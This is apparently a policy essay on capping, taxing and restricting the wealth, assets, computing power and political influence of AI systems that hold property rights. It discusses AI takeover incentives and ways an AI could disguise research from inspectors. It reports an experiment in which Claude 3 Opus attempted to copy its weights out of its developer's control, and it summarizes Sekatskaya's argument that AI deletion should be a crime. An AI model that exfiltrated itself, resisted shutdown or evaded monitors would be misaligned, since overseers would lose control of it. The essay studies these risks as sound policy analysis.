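A legislature can write a threshold as a sum of money or as a share of the economy. A fixed sum is easy to state, and it becomes stricter as the economy grows. At 5% annual growth, a fixed cap halves as a share of the economy in 14 years, and at 10% in about seven. This helps meet the dominance condition, but an AI at the cap gains nothing from general prosperity and its share of the economy falls every year, which weakens its reason to keep the peace.

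Under a share-based cap, the AI's maximum wealth rises with the economy, which gives it an interest in everyone else's success. But some dangerous things may have a fixed price. If the economy grows tenfold, a 0.1% share buys ten times as much. This hardly helps the AI compete with rivals who are also ten times richer, but it makes an engineered virus much easier to afford if the price has stayed the same.

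Either kind of cap requires valuing what the AI owns, and a share-based cap also requires an estimate of the total. Valuing an AI's assets may get harder. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, largely because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess. An AI's most valuable possession might be its own code, which would have no market price unless someone offered to buy it.

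A cap on each owner's wealth does not limit how much AI systems hold as a group. Five hundred AI systems that each held 0.1% of the economy would together hold half of it, and a single AI might reach the same share if it could split its assets among 500 copies. The dominance condition covers groups acting together, so the individual cap needs a second cap on the total held by all AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein seem unconcerned about that total. In the Windfall Trust post, they imagine AI systems consuming half of all resources, and argue that humans would still be better off once faster growth had made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If rights for AI raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, that would take about 36 years. The argument is sound as a comparison of incomes, but AI systems would then be as rich as all of humanity, and people could be far less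 safe even if they were no poorer.

### Taxing wealth, income or spending

An income tax can also hold an AI's share steady, but the rate must be higher. To keep the AI's wealth from growing faster than g after tax, the tax must take at least 1 − g/r of its income. That is 75% with a return of 20% and growth of 5%, and 90% with a return of 100% and growth of 10%. These taxes collect the same amounts as the 12.5% and 45% wealth taxes in the table. In the first case, an AI that starts the year with $100 and earns $20 pays $15 under either tax.

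The AI's loss is easier to see when the levy falls on income. In the previous section's invented game, an AI that expected ten more rounds of trade would stop trading if the levy reached 75%. It would keep trading under a 90% levy only if it expected at least 26 more rounds. Only an AI with a long and fairly certain future would accept taxes heavy enough to stop its share from growing.

An income tax also acts too slowly on a fortune that already exists. Even a 100% tax only stops the fortune from growing, and in an economy growing at 5% a year, the fortune's share would take 14 years to halve. A wealth tax can shrink the fortune as quickly as the legislature chooses.

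Existing income taxes would do even less. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate income tax could be the basis for a tax on AI systems, since it already applies to nonhuman legal persons. But companies may deduct interest and the declining value of their equipment, and these deductions roughly exempt the ordinary return on investment. If the deductions are generous enough, the tax can become a subsidy for investments made with borrowed money. An AI taxed under the same rules could keep most of the returns that make its fortune grow.

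Trammell and Patel prefer a tax on capital to a tax on spending because only redistributing capital spreads the power that comes with owning it. If the state taxed consumption progressively, the rich might also put off spending until rates fell. An AI can wait longer than any person, and a tax on its spending would reward it for saving.

A requirement to spend has the opposite effect. American law already requires charitable foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel consider a similar minimum for rich individuals, with the state confiscating any shortfall. They call this a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level, and they warn that a 5% minimum would have little effect if returns were many times higher. Nobody seems to have suggested a spending requirement for AI, but the same growth formula applies. An AI that earned a 20% return and had to spend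 12.5% of its wealth each year would hold a steady share of an economy growing at 5%, as it would under a 12.5% wealth tax.

Under a spending rule, unlike a tax, the AI would get something for its money. The prime-hunting AI of the previous section could spend the required amount on computing time and lose nothing it cared about. The participation condition is therefore much easier to meet with a spending rule than with a tax. But the rule is safe only if the AI cannot use what it buys to make itself stronger, and it might be able to use computing time that way.

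### Avi-Yonah's tax on autonomous AI

Avi-Yonah's proposal began as a lecture at Marquette University in September 2024. He estimates that only about 150 of the US tax code's roughly 5,000 pages are needed to raise and redistribute revenue. Most of the rest is meant to influence behavior, as taxes on cigarettes and gasoline are. He wants to use taxation in this way on "autonomous AI", meaning a program that learns from its own experience and that its programmers cannot fully control. ChatGPT is an example, since it has invented court cases, which its makers never intended.

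The law would first treat the program as a legal person separate from the company that owns it. Companies would have a strong reason to comply, because a company that did not place its program in a separate corporate shell would be fully liable for everything the program did. An assessor would then score the program on several kinds of harm, such as how much copyrighted material its developer trained it on or how often it produced false statements. Investors already use comparable ratings to judge companies' environmental and social records. The program would pay income tax at a rate that rose with its scores.

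Countries would collect the tax according to where the program's users live. Users rarely move to avoid tax, and they are the people the tax is meant to protect, whereas programmers and servers can be anywhere, often in a tax haven. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with earlier proposals. Some writers had proposed taxing AI systems as separate entities with an "electronic ability to pay", and others wanted a tax on data. Avi-Yonah and colleagues reject the data tax because it treats all data alike, even though more data can sometimes reduce harm, for instance by making false statements less common.

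Avi-Yonah has given two different accounts of whose behavior the tax would change. In the lecture, he said that an AI would not respond to incentives, so the tax had to influence executives and shareholders. In a later interview published by Michigan Law, he imagined giving an AI agent a bank account and telling it to maximize the balance by all lawful means. The agent would then avoid harm to keep its tax rate low.

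That second version is close to what Salib and Goldstein want, an AI that obeys the law because it has money to lose. But it fits badly with the dominance condition. The tax rate depends on the harm an AI does, not on how much it owns, so the best-behaved AI would pay the least tax and grow fastest. The instruction to maximize a bank balance would also create an AI that never has enough money, the hardest kind to limit. Avi-Yonah did not design the tax for this problem; he and his co-authors restrict it to narrow AI, and the lecture leaves aside systems as capable as humans.

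The design could still be useful if the assessor counted size as a harm. Avi-Yonah and Lior Frank made a similar case in a 2020 article on antitrust, which argued for progressive corporate tax rates. Scoring size would also ease Avi-Yonah's main worry, which is who sets the scores. He fears giving the tax authorities that much power and would prefer an outside agency. An agency has less room for favoritism when it measures assets than when it decides how much harm a false statement did.

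The tax scholar Harpaz is skeptical of treating AI systems as taxpayers, according to *SSRN Review Roundup Eyal Reviews Harpaz's Taxing AI* (Eyal 2026). Harpaz argues that it would require new statutes and a decision about which systems qualify, and that humans would bear the cost in the end. The last point is right about a program whose profits go to a company's shareholders, but it is weaker for AI-held assets in the sense used here, because no human ultimately owns them. People might still bear some of the cost through higher prices. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists who actually pays among the questions that writers on capital taxes tend to conflate.

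### Goals that an AI can satisfy and goals it cannot

Whether an AI would keep trading near a wealth cap depends on what it wants the money for. Suppose it wants a modest, fixed amount, such as enough to pay for the computing power to run itself indefinitely. A cap above that amount wouldn't interfere with its goal, but a cap below it would make the goal impossible to reach lawfully, so trade would lose much of its appeal even before the AI reached the cap.

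A steep tax may increase lawful trade by an AI with limited goals, provided the goal stays within reach. If the AI needs $1 million and the government takes half of what it earns, it has to earn $2 million, so it works longer and its customers benefit. Once it reaches its goal, only the risk of losing what it has keeps it peaceful.

The results are reversed for an AI that values wealth for its own sake and always wants more. Once it reaches a hard cap, it gains nothing from another sale, and a war might remove the cap. Under a 90% tax, it would still keep a tenth of each new gain. That may be too little to outweigh the expected gains from an attack, but it adds up if the AI expects a long future.

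The prime-hunting AI lies between these cases. It always wants more money, but only to spend on finding primes. Under a wealth cap, it would keep trading because it could still earn a large income and spend it on computing time before the government counted its assets. The cap would, however, keep it from buying its own data centers. An income cap would remove its reason to trade once it reached the limit, because further sales would bring no more primes.

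Korinek and Lockwood's model contains an AI of roughly this kind. It values each doubling of its spending equally, so it devotes the same fraction of its output to its own goals whatever the tax rate. This is mildly encouraging, because a heavy tax need not make an AI stop investing. But the result follows from that one assumption about the AI's preferences, and the AI in the model cannot fight, hide its wealth or refuse to work.

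A limit must also leave an AI with more than it could expect to win by force. In the bargaining example of the previous section, war destroys 20% of all resources, so an AI with a probability p of winning expects 0.8p. A cap at 10% of the economy would satisfy the AI only if it thought its chance of winning was 12.5% or less. The threshold falls to 1.25% for a cap of 1%, and to 0.125% for a cap of 0.1%. Growth that depends on peace would raise these thresholds somewhat, as would income that the AI can spend freely. Even so, a cap low enough to look obviously safe may be acceptable only to an AI that thinks it has almost no chance of winning.

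Nobody can yet determine an AI's goals reliably enough to match a tax schedule to them. A steep rate that stays below 100% would be a reasonable hedge. At moderate returns, a 50% tax on wealth above the threshold acts almost like a cap, but each extra dollar is still worth something to an AI that cannot be satisfied. The hedge is weaker at very high returns, where the tax lets the AI's share of wealth settle much further above the threshold.

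### The temptation to take more

An AI would have to trust that the government would not later raise a tolerable tax to an intolerable level. Salib and Goldstein are reassured that governments rarely tax immigrants and foreign companies so heavily that their rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the trade that made those rights worth granting.

This is fair for ordinary times, but foreign companies have protections that an AI might lack. They can leave, and they usually have a home government that can complain or retaliate. Even so, they have suffered when their investments were large and hard to move. In the 1970s, Libya and Venezuela nationalized foreign oil operations after the companies had paid for the wells.

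Economists know this as a problem of time inconsistency. A tax announced in advance discourages investment, while a surprise tax on existing capital cannot, because the owner has already built the factory. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without human labor, one of the best policies is to tax the capital that exists at the start, and any fixed resources such as land, at close to 100%, and never to tax the returns on new capital. But a year later there is more capital in place, and the next government can make the same calculation again. An AI that understood this would not believe the promise not to tax those returns, so it would hide its assets or avoid building up any that a government could seize.

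Salib and Goldstein's reasoning makes the danger look greater. Both sides gain from a contract, but the tax rate only determines how they split the gain, and raising it moves money from the AI to humans. So a promise to keep taxes moderate has the same weakness they find in a promise not to delete the AI, even if the contracts themselves do not.

Thompson's comparison between seizing wealth and taxing it gives a rough measure of how tempted a government would be to seize an AI's fortune. Suppose the fortune stays the same size each year after tax, and seizing it would end all future revenue. A government that collects a fraction τ each year will prefer to keep taxing if it values a dollar next year at 1 − τ or more today. That threshold is 96 cents at a 4% tax and 87.5 cents at a 12.5% tax. A government facing an election could more easily meet the lower threshold. If the fortune grows, continuing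 to tax it becomes more attractive at either rate. A light tax thus gives an AI the best terms at first but leaves a government with the most to gain from seizing the fortune later.

Politicians are already considering large levies on AI capital, though on companies rather than AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity into a public fund, which would distribute 5% of its value each year (Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, new companies would also pay the tax once, when their annual AI sales reached $200 million.

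An AI that owned assets under a similar rule would lose half of everything by crossing the threshold, so growing just past it would make no sense unless the AI expected to more than double in value. A tax on only the part above the threshold avoids this problem. The AI would also have to consider whether a legislature that had taken half once would do it again. Avi-Yonah notes that a government could collect more shares every year, which might eventually leave private shareholders with nothing.

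An AI that could move its assets abroad would be protected from confiscation, as foreign companies are, but it could also escape a tax meant to contain it. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who holds equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5%, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100%, this takes a year. The high returns that make a high tax necessary also make it easier to avoid, so Trammell and Patel think such a tax would need agreement among governments.

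A better protection may be to tax humans and AI systems on the same schedule, as Salib and Goldstein's sentence about large fortunes implies. Any increase would then fall on rich people too, and they can vote and lobby against it. A single schedule would also leave Assadi's argument intact. But it would be harder to pass, since human billionaires would resist a rate steep enough to contain an AI. It would also protect AI systems only while humans still held many of the large fortunes. If nearly everyone above the threshold were an AI, human voters could raise the rate at little cost to themselves.

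## Assets and activities closed to AI

Caps and taxes limit how much an AI owns. A legislature could instead limit what an AI may buy, letting it grow rich in assets that would not help it win a war. For example, an AI with $1 billion in government bonds is less dangerous than one with $100 million in missiles.

Closing some assets to AI could lower the share of resources it needs before it prefers peace. In the earlier bargaining example, each percentage point of resources added a full point to the AI's chance of winning a war, and the AI needed 40% of everything before it preferred peace. If closed assets cut that effect to a quarter of a point, it would need only 10%.

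*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how humans could lose influence without any AI revolt, lists restrictions on AI ownership of assets among its remedies but does not specify which assets. Salib and Goldstein name weapons. Most other candidates for restriction come from laws on foreign investors and banks. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), however, Assadi says that an AI with stable goals should be able to hold anything a human can, including stocks, land and bonds.

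### What an AI would lose

Weapons are the easiest case for a ban, because they give an AI the most direct power over people and few goals require them. Under a ban, an AI would have to rely on the police to protect its property, as most companies do. Defining a weapon is harder. Salib and Goldstein mention cyberattacks, bioterrorism and lethal drones as ways an AI could harm people. An AI can write attack software itself, and laboratory equipment and drones have ordinary uses, so a ban would probably also require licensing dual-use goods.

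Whoever owns energy and other infrastructure has power over everyone who depends on it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could together own enough to withhold resources from humans. An AI barred from owning a power plant could still buy electricity on a long-term contract, though its supply would be less secure. Its dependence would also help keep the peace, because a war could cut off its power if people ran the grid. An AI with its own automated grid would not face that risk.

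A controlling share in a company lets an investor direct assets worth far more than the investment. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls the third with about 13% of its value. An AI at its wealth cap could control more than seven times its fortune this way. It could also use the company to buy a power plant that it could not buy directly. An AI barred from controlling companies could still save through bonds, small stakes and nonvoting shares, but it would lose the profits from running businesses better than people do. US banking law treats 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, and a legislature could use the same threshold.

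Land provides sites for data centers, and some of it overlooks military bases. An AI barred from owning land could still rent it, but the landlord might refuse to renew the lease. The rent would give people an income even if their labor became worthless. However, a ban on ownership would weaken Assadi's argument for peace, because an AI that could never own land would have less reason to care about land titles.

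An AI's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can copy, run or retrain the AI. Owning its weights would give an AI some protection against deletion and retraining, and perhaps a better claim to its earnings. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that starts its own company and sells medical software based on its developer's patents. The developer could recover the value of the unauthorized use, so the company's output would essentially belong to the developer. An AI might face a similar claim if someone else owned its weights.

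*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping AI agents as property, with a registered owner or controller responsible for each one. It also describes Scotland's 2026 law on digital assets, which uses a test of rivalrousness, meaning roughly that one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. A file that anyone can copy might fail this test, so a legislature that wanted AI systems to own their weights might have to define the right from scratch. Such a right could let an AI stop others from altering its weights without letting it alter or copy them itself, much as the owner of a historic building can keep strangers out but may need permission to rebuild it.

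### Self-improvement, replication and privacy

Salib and Goldstein would limit what an AI can buy, and they also suggest a duty not to improve its own capabilities without human oversight. Approved upgrades would still be allowed. The closest human equivalent to a right to self-improvement is the right to public schooling in some state constitutions, but schooling doesn't make a person dramatically more powerful than everyone else. Salib has argued elsewhere that an AI with goals would have its own reasons not to improve itself rapidly. If so, this duty would be a small burden on the AI.

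They would also deny AI systems a right to replicate without oversight, although the US Supreme Court has called procreation a basic civil right for humans. Many copies that coordinated easily might no longer need to trade with humans. A successful AI could lose a lot of income under this restriction, because making a copy is its easiest way to take on more work. Licensing each copy would let it expand under supervision.

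Salib and Goldstein argue that denying AI systems broad privacy may not wrong them if they do not value privacy for its own sake. They would require AI systems to disclose information, much as public companies must report regularly in return for access to stock markets. An AI might have to log how much computing power it used for each task, cooperate with monitoring and give regulators a copy of its weights.

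An AI that hands over its weights could lose a great deal. Anyone with the copy could put it to work without paying, in competition with the original, or use it to predict how the original would bargain. The duty to hand over weights would be easier to accept if inspectors could test the copy but not put it to work, and if the AI could sue for misuse.

Salib and Goldstein think such duties are enforceable only if AI systems also have rights, because rights give them something to lose. A court could then take some of an AI's money or bar it from certain transactions, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose a license.

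### Penalties based on power gained

Courts usually set damages by the harm done, so an AI that secretly trained a more capable version of itself might owe nothing. Salib and Goldstein would therefore base penalties on how far a violation moves an AI toward ungovernable power.

A simple calculation shows how large the penalties might have to be. Suppose a violation raises an AI's chance of gaining decisive power by Δ, the AI values that power at V dollars, and the authorities catch a fraction d of violations. A fine F deters the AI only if

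F > ΔV/d.

Suppose V is $1 trillion and the authorities catch one violation in five. A violation that raises the AI's chance by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million to it, so the fine must exceed $500 million. If the violation raises the chance by 1 percentage point, the fine must exceed $50 billion. An AI worth $1 billion could not pay that, and the risk of bankruptcy would not deter it. Fines can therefore discourage small steps toward power but not large ones, which the law would have to make physically difficult.

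No court could measure Δ or V precisely, so a workable law would probably set fixed penalties for particular violations, such as each hour of unlogged computing, and raise them steeply for larger violations.

Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties could prevent AI systems from trading productively. They are partly reassured because harsh penalties burden unusually competent actors less, since those actors find compliance easy. But competence protects an AI only from its own mistakes. If the penalty were the loss of everything it owned, and courts wrongly convicted 2% of innocent AI systems each year, an innocent AI would have about a one-in-three chance of ruin within 20 years.

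Making every penalty equally severe would also leave an AI with no reason to stop after a small violation. An AI that had hidden one hour of computing would face the same penalty as one that had built an army. Salib and Goldstein would avoid this by setting small penalties for small violations.

### Computing power

In Salib and Goldstein's vaccine example, the AI takes payment in computing time because it needs computing time for any goal, including research that would make it more capable. They propose a duty to log computing use, but no limit on that use and no license requirement. A legislature that wanted to go further could choose among three rules.

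| Rule | What the AI could buy | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No computing power | Whether it pays for or controls any computers | Little reason to trade |
| Metered allowance | A fixed amount, for any purpose | The total it uses | Better software makes the allowance go further |
| License by use | Any amount, for approved purposes | What each computation is for | The AI can disguise its research |

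A ban would do the most to prevent dominance, but the prime-hunting AI would have almost nothing left to work for. It would also depend entirely on whoever ran the computers it needed to exist.

A computing allowance would let an AI pursue its goals on a limited scale. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations a year at 40% of its top speed, so an AI with a thousand of them would need about eight years to reach that threshold. If software became twice as efficient every year, the AI could do equivalent work in about three. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the allowance, and each cut would give an AI reason to expect further cuts. An AI that used its full allowance would also gain nothing from earning more money, unless it wanted something other than computing.

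A license by use fits the prime-hunting AI better. The AI could buy as much computing time as it could afford to look for primes, so it would always have a reason to trade. But inspectors would need to understand what it was computing. An AI could work out a better training method during an approved mathematical project, and its notes might look like more mathematics. To benefit from the method, it would usually have to carry out a training run, which is larger than the research and easier for inspectors to detect.

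A legislature could give each AI a small allowance of computing time for any purpose and require a license for more. The AI would rent this time from human-owned data centers instead of buying chips, so the operators could measure its use and cut it off after a serious violation. This seems the most promising arrangement, but the AI would have to trust the operators not to cut it off without cause.

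In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) rejects this kind of dependence. The paper, part of a broader case for a social contract between humans and AI, proposes that an AI own its weights and the computing resources "required for its existence". These rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity, and deleting the AI would be a crime. Sekatskaya argues that an AI's main reason to attempt a takeover is that humans can turn it off.

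In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus opportunities to copy its weights out of the company's control. In one setting, the model tried to do so 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% in baseline scenarios without information about new training. This suggests that the prospect of retraining can lead a model to try to escape, but the experiment did not test whether a model would be more peaceful if it owned its weights.

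Sekatskaya's property claim may be compatible with a metered allowance of computing power, because an AI needs far less to exist than to train a stronger successor. Sekatskaya's position conflicts more with Salib and Goldstein's on what an AI may do with its weights. Sekatskaya would let the AI modify them, protect it from interference without its consent, and judge it by its behavior without policing its private thoughts. An AI could then lawfully become much stronger unobserved, which would violate the dominance condition.

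Copying makes the proposal harder still, because if an AI could copy itself a million times, each copy might have an inalienable claim to enough computing power to exist. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count such agents and expects societies to extend rights gradually as trust grows. Until someone settles that question, limits on replication would have to come before any guaranteed right to computing power.

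### Lessons from screening foreign investors

The United States already restricts what foreign buyers can acquire. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security. In its report for 2025, CFIUS lists concerns about weapons makers, energy companies, telecommunications, chip design, biotechnology and land near military bases. The list covers most of the assets discussed here, although it wasn't designed for AI.

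CFIUS often looks for conditions that would make a purchase safe. It can require a voting trust, in which trustees vote the foreign owner's shares, or limit who can access a technology. A similar trust could let an AI collect dividends from a power company while humans controlled the company.

CFIUS lets most investment through. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, counts 347 filings in 2025. CFIUS imposed conditions on about 12% of the 207 full notices. Investors abandoned seven deals because they could not agree with the committee on adequate conditions, and the president prohibited two. One order forced the Chinese-owned company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, which it had already bought. A similar system for AI would probably still allow plenty of lawful trade.

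CFIUS has more trouble finding the deals it should review, because most filings are voluntary. In 2025, it identified thousands of potential unreported transactions, investigated 90 and requested filings for nine. Many of the others may have been harmless, so these numbers do not show how many dangerous deals it missed. The agencies were monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of the year but made only 40 site visits, or about one for every six sets, down from 79 visits the year before. Inspectors found violations, but CFIUS disclosed no fines. By the formula above, such infrequent inspections would call for larger penalties.

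The speed of review would be another problem. CFIUS has 45 days for a full review and can add 45 for an investigation, and gaps in government funding paused these deadlines for more than 120 days in 2025. AI systems could make thousands of purchases in that time. An agency would have to ignore small purchases, but an AI might then use them to gradually buy up an industry. CFIUS already considers whether an investor has made several purchases in one sector, and an AI regulator would need to do the same.

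The Treasury is testing a program that collects information from trusted investors before they propose a deal. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that the full version should begin in 2027. An AI regulator could also approve trusted AIs as owners in advance, but an update can quickly change an AI, so the approval would have to end whenever someone significantly altered its weights.

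### Lessons from separating banks and commerce

American banking law offers a simpler model, in which one class of owners may not buy a whole class of assets. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* explains that US law generally prohibits commercial companies from owning federally insured banks because of the risks and conflicts of interest. A retailer that owned a bank could, for instance, direct loans to its own suppliers and refuse its competitors. An AI that owned a bank could similarly use other people's deposits to finance its projects, which would extend its influence well beyond its own wealth.

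A flat prohibition is easier to enforce than a case-by-case review because the regulator only has to identify who owns the bank. But what the prohibition covers depends on how the law defines a bank. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that industrial banks, a type of state-chartered lender, have federal deposit insurance but do not count as banks under the Bank Holding Company Act. A carmaker or retailer may therefore own one. Wilmarth (2024) and three advocacy groups complained that these owners escape the oversight that Congress applies to owners of other banks.

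After Walmart proposed an industrial bank in the early 2000s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) temporarily stopped considering applications for such banks from commercial companies. It approved very few over the next two decades, according to Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026). Under President Biden, the agency proposed a rule that would have made applicants prove their independence from their parent companies. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in July 2025, American Banker's *FDIC clears way for Stellantis ILC charter* reports. Between January and June 2026, it conditionally approved banks for Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and the brokerage firm Edward Jones.

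As conditions of approval, Ford's and General Motors' banks must keep capital equal to at least 15% of their assets, and their parent companies must support them, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Senators Warren and Kim still called the exception a "crack in the wall" between banking and commerce and asked the FDIC to again stop considering applications. The policy changed without a new law from Congress. A ban on AI ownership of computing power or infrastructure could weaken in the same way if an agency had wide discretion over exceptions.

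Traditional lenders also have a financial reason to defend the banking rule, and they have long opposed these new competitors, according to Reuters' *FDIC clears way for Ford, General Motors to set up industrial banks* (2026). A ban on AI buyers might have fewer such defenders, because anyone selling a power plant or a data center would want more bidders. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people have more reason to get around a restriction the more value it sacrifices, and that countries with looser rules may become richer. It therefore predicts that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps. A ban on AI buying weapons should last longer than a ban on AI buying computing power, because few honest buyers would miss the weapons, while both the AI and the seller would want to evade the ban on computing power.

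## Bans on political spending and other influence

A wealth cap, a tax or a list of assets closed to AIs lasts only as long as the legislature keeps it. An AI that could buy political influence might get all of them repealed without breaking any law, so a ban on political spending would help protect the other limits. Salib and Goldstein have proposed that AIs have a duty not to invest in political influence, but they do not define influence. Laws on corporations and foreigners offer more detailed models.

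### Six ways to gain influence

An owner can donate to candidates or spend independently, for instance on advertisements that no campaign has approved. It can lobby legislators, buy media companies or hire former officials. It can also talk to voters directly, which may cost very little. A ban on election spending would stop only some of these activities.

| Channel | Does a ban on election spending reach it? | US rule that a legislature could borrow |
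|---|---|---|
| Donations to candidates | Yes | Ban on corporate contributions |
| Independent spending | Yes | Ban on election spending by foreign nationals |
| Lobbying | No | Registration of people who do political work for foreigners |
| Media ownership | No | 20% limit on foreign ownership of a company with a broadcast license |
| Hiring former officials | No | Waiting periods before former officials may lobby |
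| Direct persuasion | Only if the AI pays for an audience | None that fits well |

Media ownership is the largest gap in bans on political spending. Montana and Hawaii both passed laws in 2026 against corporate election spending, and both exempt news organizations. An AI under a similar law could buy a newspaper and use it to support candidates. The limit on foreign ownership of broadcasters would not help much, because newspapers and websites do not need a license. To close the gap, a legislature would have to make media companies a closed asset.

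The rules on former officials have a different weakness. A former US senator must wait two years before lobbying Congress, but can advise a company on strategy immediately. The rule also applies only to the senator, not to the employer. To stop an AI from gaining influence this way, the law would have to forbid it to employ recent officials in any role.

### Political rights as a claim on money or as a safeguard

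Salib and Goldstein discuss voting, free speech, assembly and campaign contributions together as political rights, and offer two models of what these rights are for.

In the distributional model, interest groups use politics to move money to themselves. Granting AI systems political rights would then amount to promising them a share of government spending. Every dollar they received would come from humans, who would have the same reason to break this promise as they would to break a promise not to delete an AI.

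In the procedural model, political rights protect other rights. If an AI had no say in lawmaking, a later government could cancel the AI's contracts or tax its property until it was worthless. A vote or a voice would help the AI prevent this, and so give it more reason to trust the law and keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. Such rights would do little for human safety under the distributional model. They might help under the procedural model, but many people and companies already have secure property without political rights.

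The participation and dominance conditions also conflict under the procedural model, because an AI that can vote against confiscation can also vote against a wealth cap. If every copy had a vote, an AI could win an election by making enough copies of itself.

### Whether an owner can do without a political voice

In the invented trading game, an AI will accept a levy of up to 75% if each round has a 90% chance of leading to another. Suppose that an AI without a political voice faces a higher risk of confiscation, which lowers the chance of another round to 80%. The AI then expects only five rounds and will accept a levy of at most 50%. A ban on political influence could therefore make a heavy levy unworkable, even if the AI had no interest in politics for its own sake.

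Salib and Goldstein answer this worry by pointing to non-citizen immigrants and foreign corporations, whose property is fairly secure although they lack some or all political rights.

Trade has not always protected non-citizens from hostile laws. In 1913 California barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland. The law, which stood until 1952, was aimed at Japanese farmers, who were productive and traded with their neighbors but could not become citizens or vote. White farmers wanted less competition, and AI systems would compete with many more people.

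Non-citizens today also have protections that an AI might lack. They mostly pay taxes under the same laws as voters, many have relatives who vote, and many can eventually become citizens. An AI could have the first of these protections if humans and AI systems paid tax on the same schedule.

Foreign companies may lobby in Washington, and the American employees of their US subsidiaries may fund political action committees. An AI barred from both lobbying and election spending would have less political influence than a foreign carmaker. The example of foreign companies therefore supports a ban on election spending by AIs better than a ban on every kind of political participation.

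Access to courts can partly replace a political voice. During the First World War, the US government took over contracts for two ships that an American yard was building for a Russian company. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution entitled the company to compensation even though it was foreign. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI with enforceable contracts would also need a right to due process. A right to compensation for seized property would reassure the AI more, though it would not protect the AI from ordinary taxes. Lawmakers could also let AI systems submit written evidence in public, so that the systems could object to a bad law without paying anyone.

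### The US law that a ban would meet

Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, and the ban still applies. Lawmakers could extend it to AI systems fairly easily, because courts have long accepted limits on money that goes directly to a candidate and might buy favors.

Independent spending is harder to restrict. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Court ruled 5–4 that the government may not ban independent political spending just because the spender is a corporation. As Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026) explains, a company that wants to defeat a candidate can now spend any amount if it does not coordinate with an opponent's campaign.

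The ruling also rejected the argument that supporters of a limit on AI would most naturally make. In 1990 the Court had let Michigan restrict corporate spending because large corporate fortunes, which might have little to do with public support for the company's ideas, could distort elections. *Citizens United* overruled that decision, so a legislature could no longer justify a ban merely by pointing out that AI systems were rich.

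*Bluman v. FEC* (2011) offers a better justification. A Canadian lawyer working temporarily in New York wanted to donate to candidates and print flyers supporting President Obama. A federal court upheld the law that stopped him, on the grounds that a political community may exclude outsiders from choosing its government. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without hearing argument. An AI is not a citizen either, so the same reasoning could support a ban on AI election spending.

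But the *Bluman* court read the law as covering only spending for or against particular candidates, so foreigners may still pay for advertisements about issues. This exception would matter a great deal for AI, because an AI that wanted to keep its property would care more about wealth taxes than about any one candidate. It could run advertisements against such taxes without mentioning an election.

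In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court considered a requirement that charities receiving government money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had already ruled that this violated the free speech rights of American charities, but it now held that their foreign affiliates had no such rights. The affiliates were legally separate organizations operating abroad, and the charities could not extend their own rights to them. The ruling would not settle the case of an AI running in a Virginia data center, because that AI does not operate abroad. It does show that an entity can own property and make contracts without having free speech rights, and that a close connection to an American rights holder does not give it those rights.

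In a 2024 article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues more broadly that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with a constitutional right to free speech is communicating. The AI has no such right, and its developer built it to produce almost any text, so a particular answer does not express the developer's views.

Legal capacity could weaken the first part of that argument. Corporations also exist only because the law created them, yet they have free speech rights. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, their lawyers would claim the same treatment. The best reply is that *Citizens United* described a corporation as an association of citizens, whereas AI-held assets have no citizens behind them. But listeners also have rights. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.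 The foreign publishers did not need free speech rights for their readers to win. Voters who wanted to hear an AI's opinions could make the same claim, so a ban on AI speech would be harder to defend than a ban on AI donations.

### Montana's attempt to withhold the power to spend

Montana is testing a way around *Citizens United* that might work better for restricting AI than for restricting companies. Its voters approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34% on November 3, 2026. According to Common Dreams, the initiative bars "artificial persons" from spending anything of value to influence elections, and the term includes corporations, nonprofits, trusts, partnerships and trade associations.

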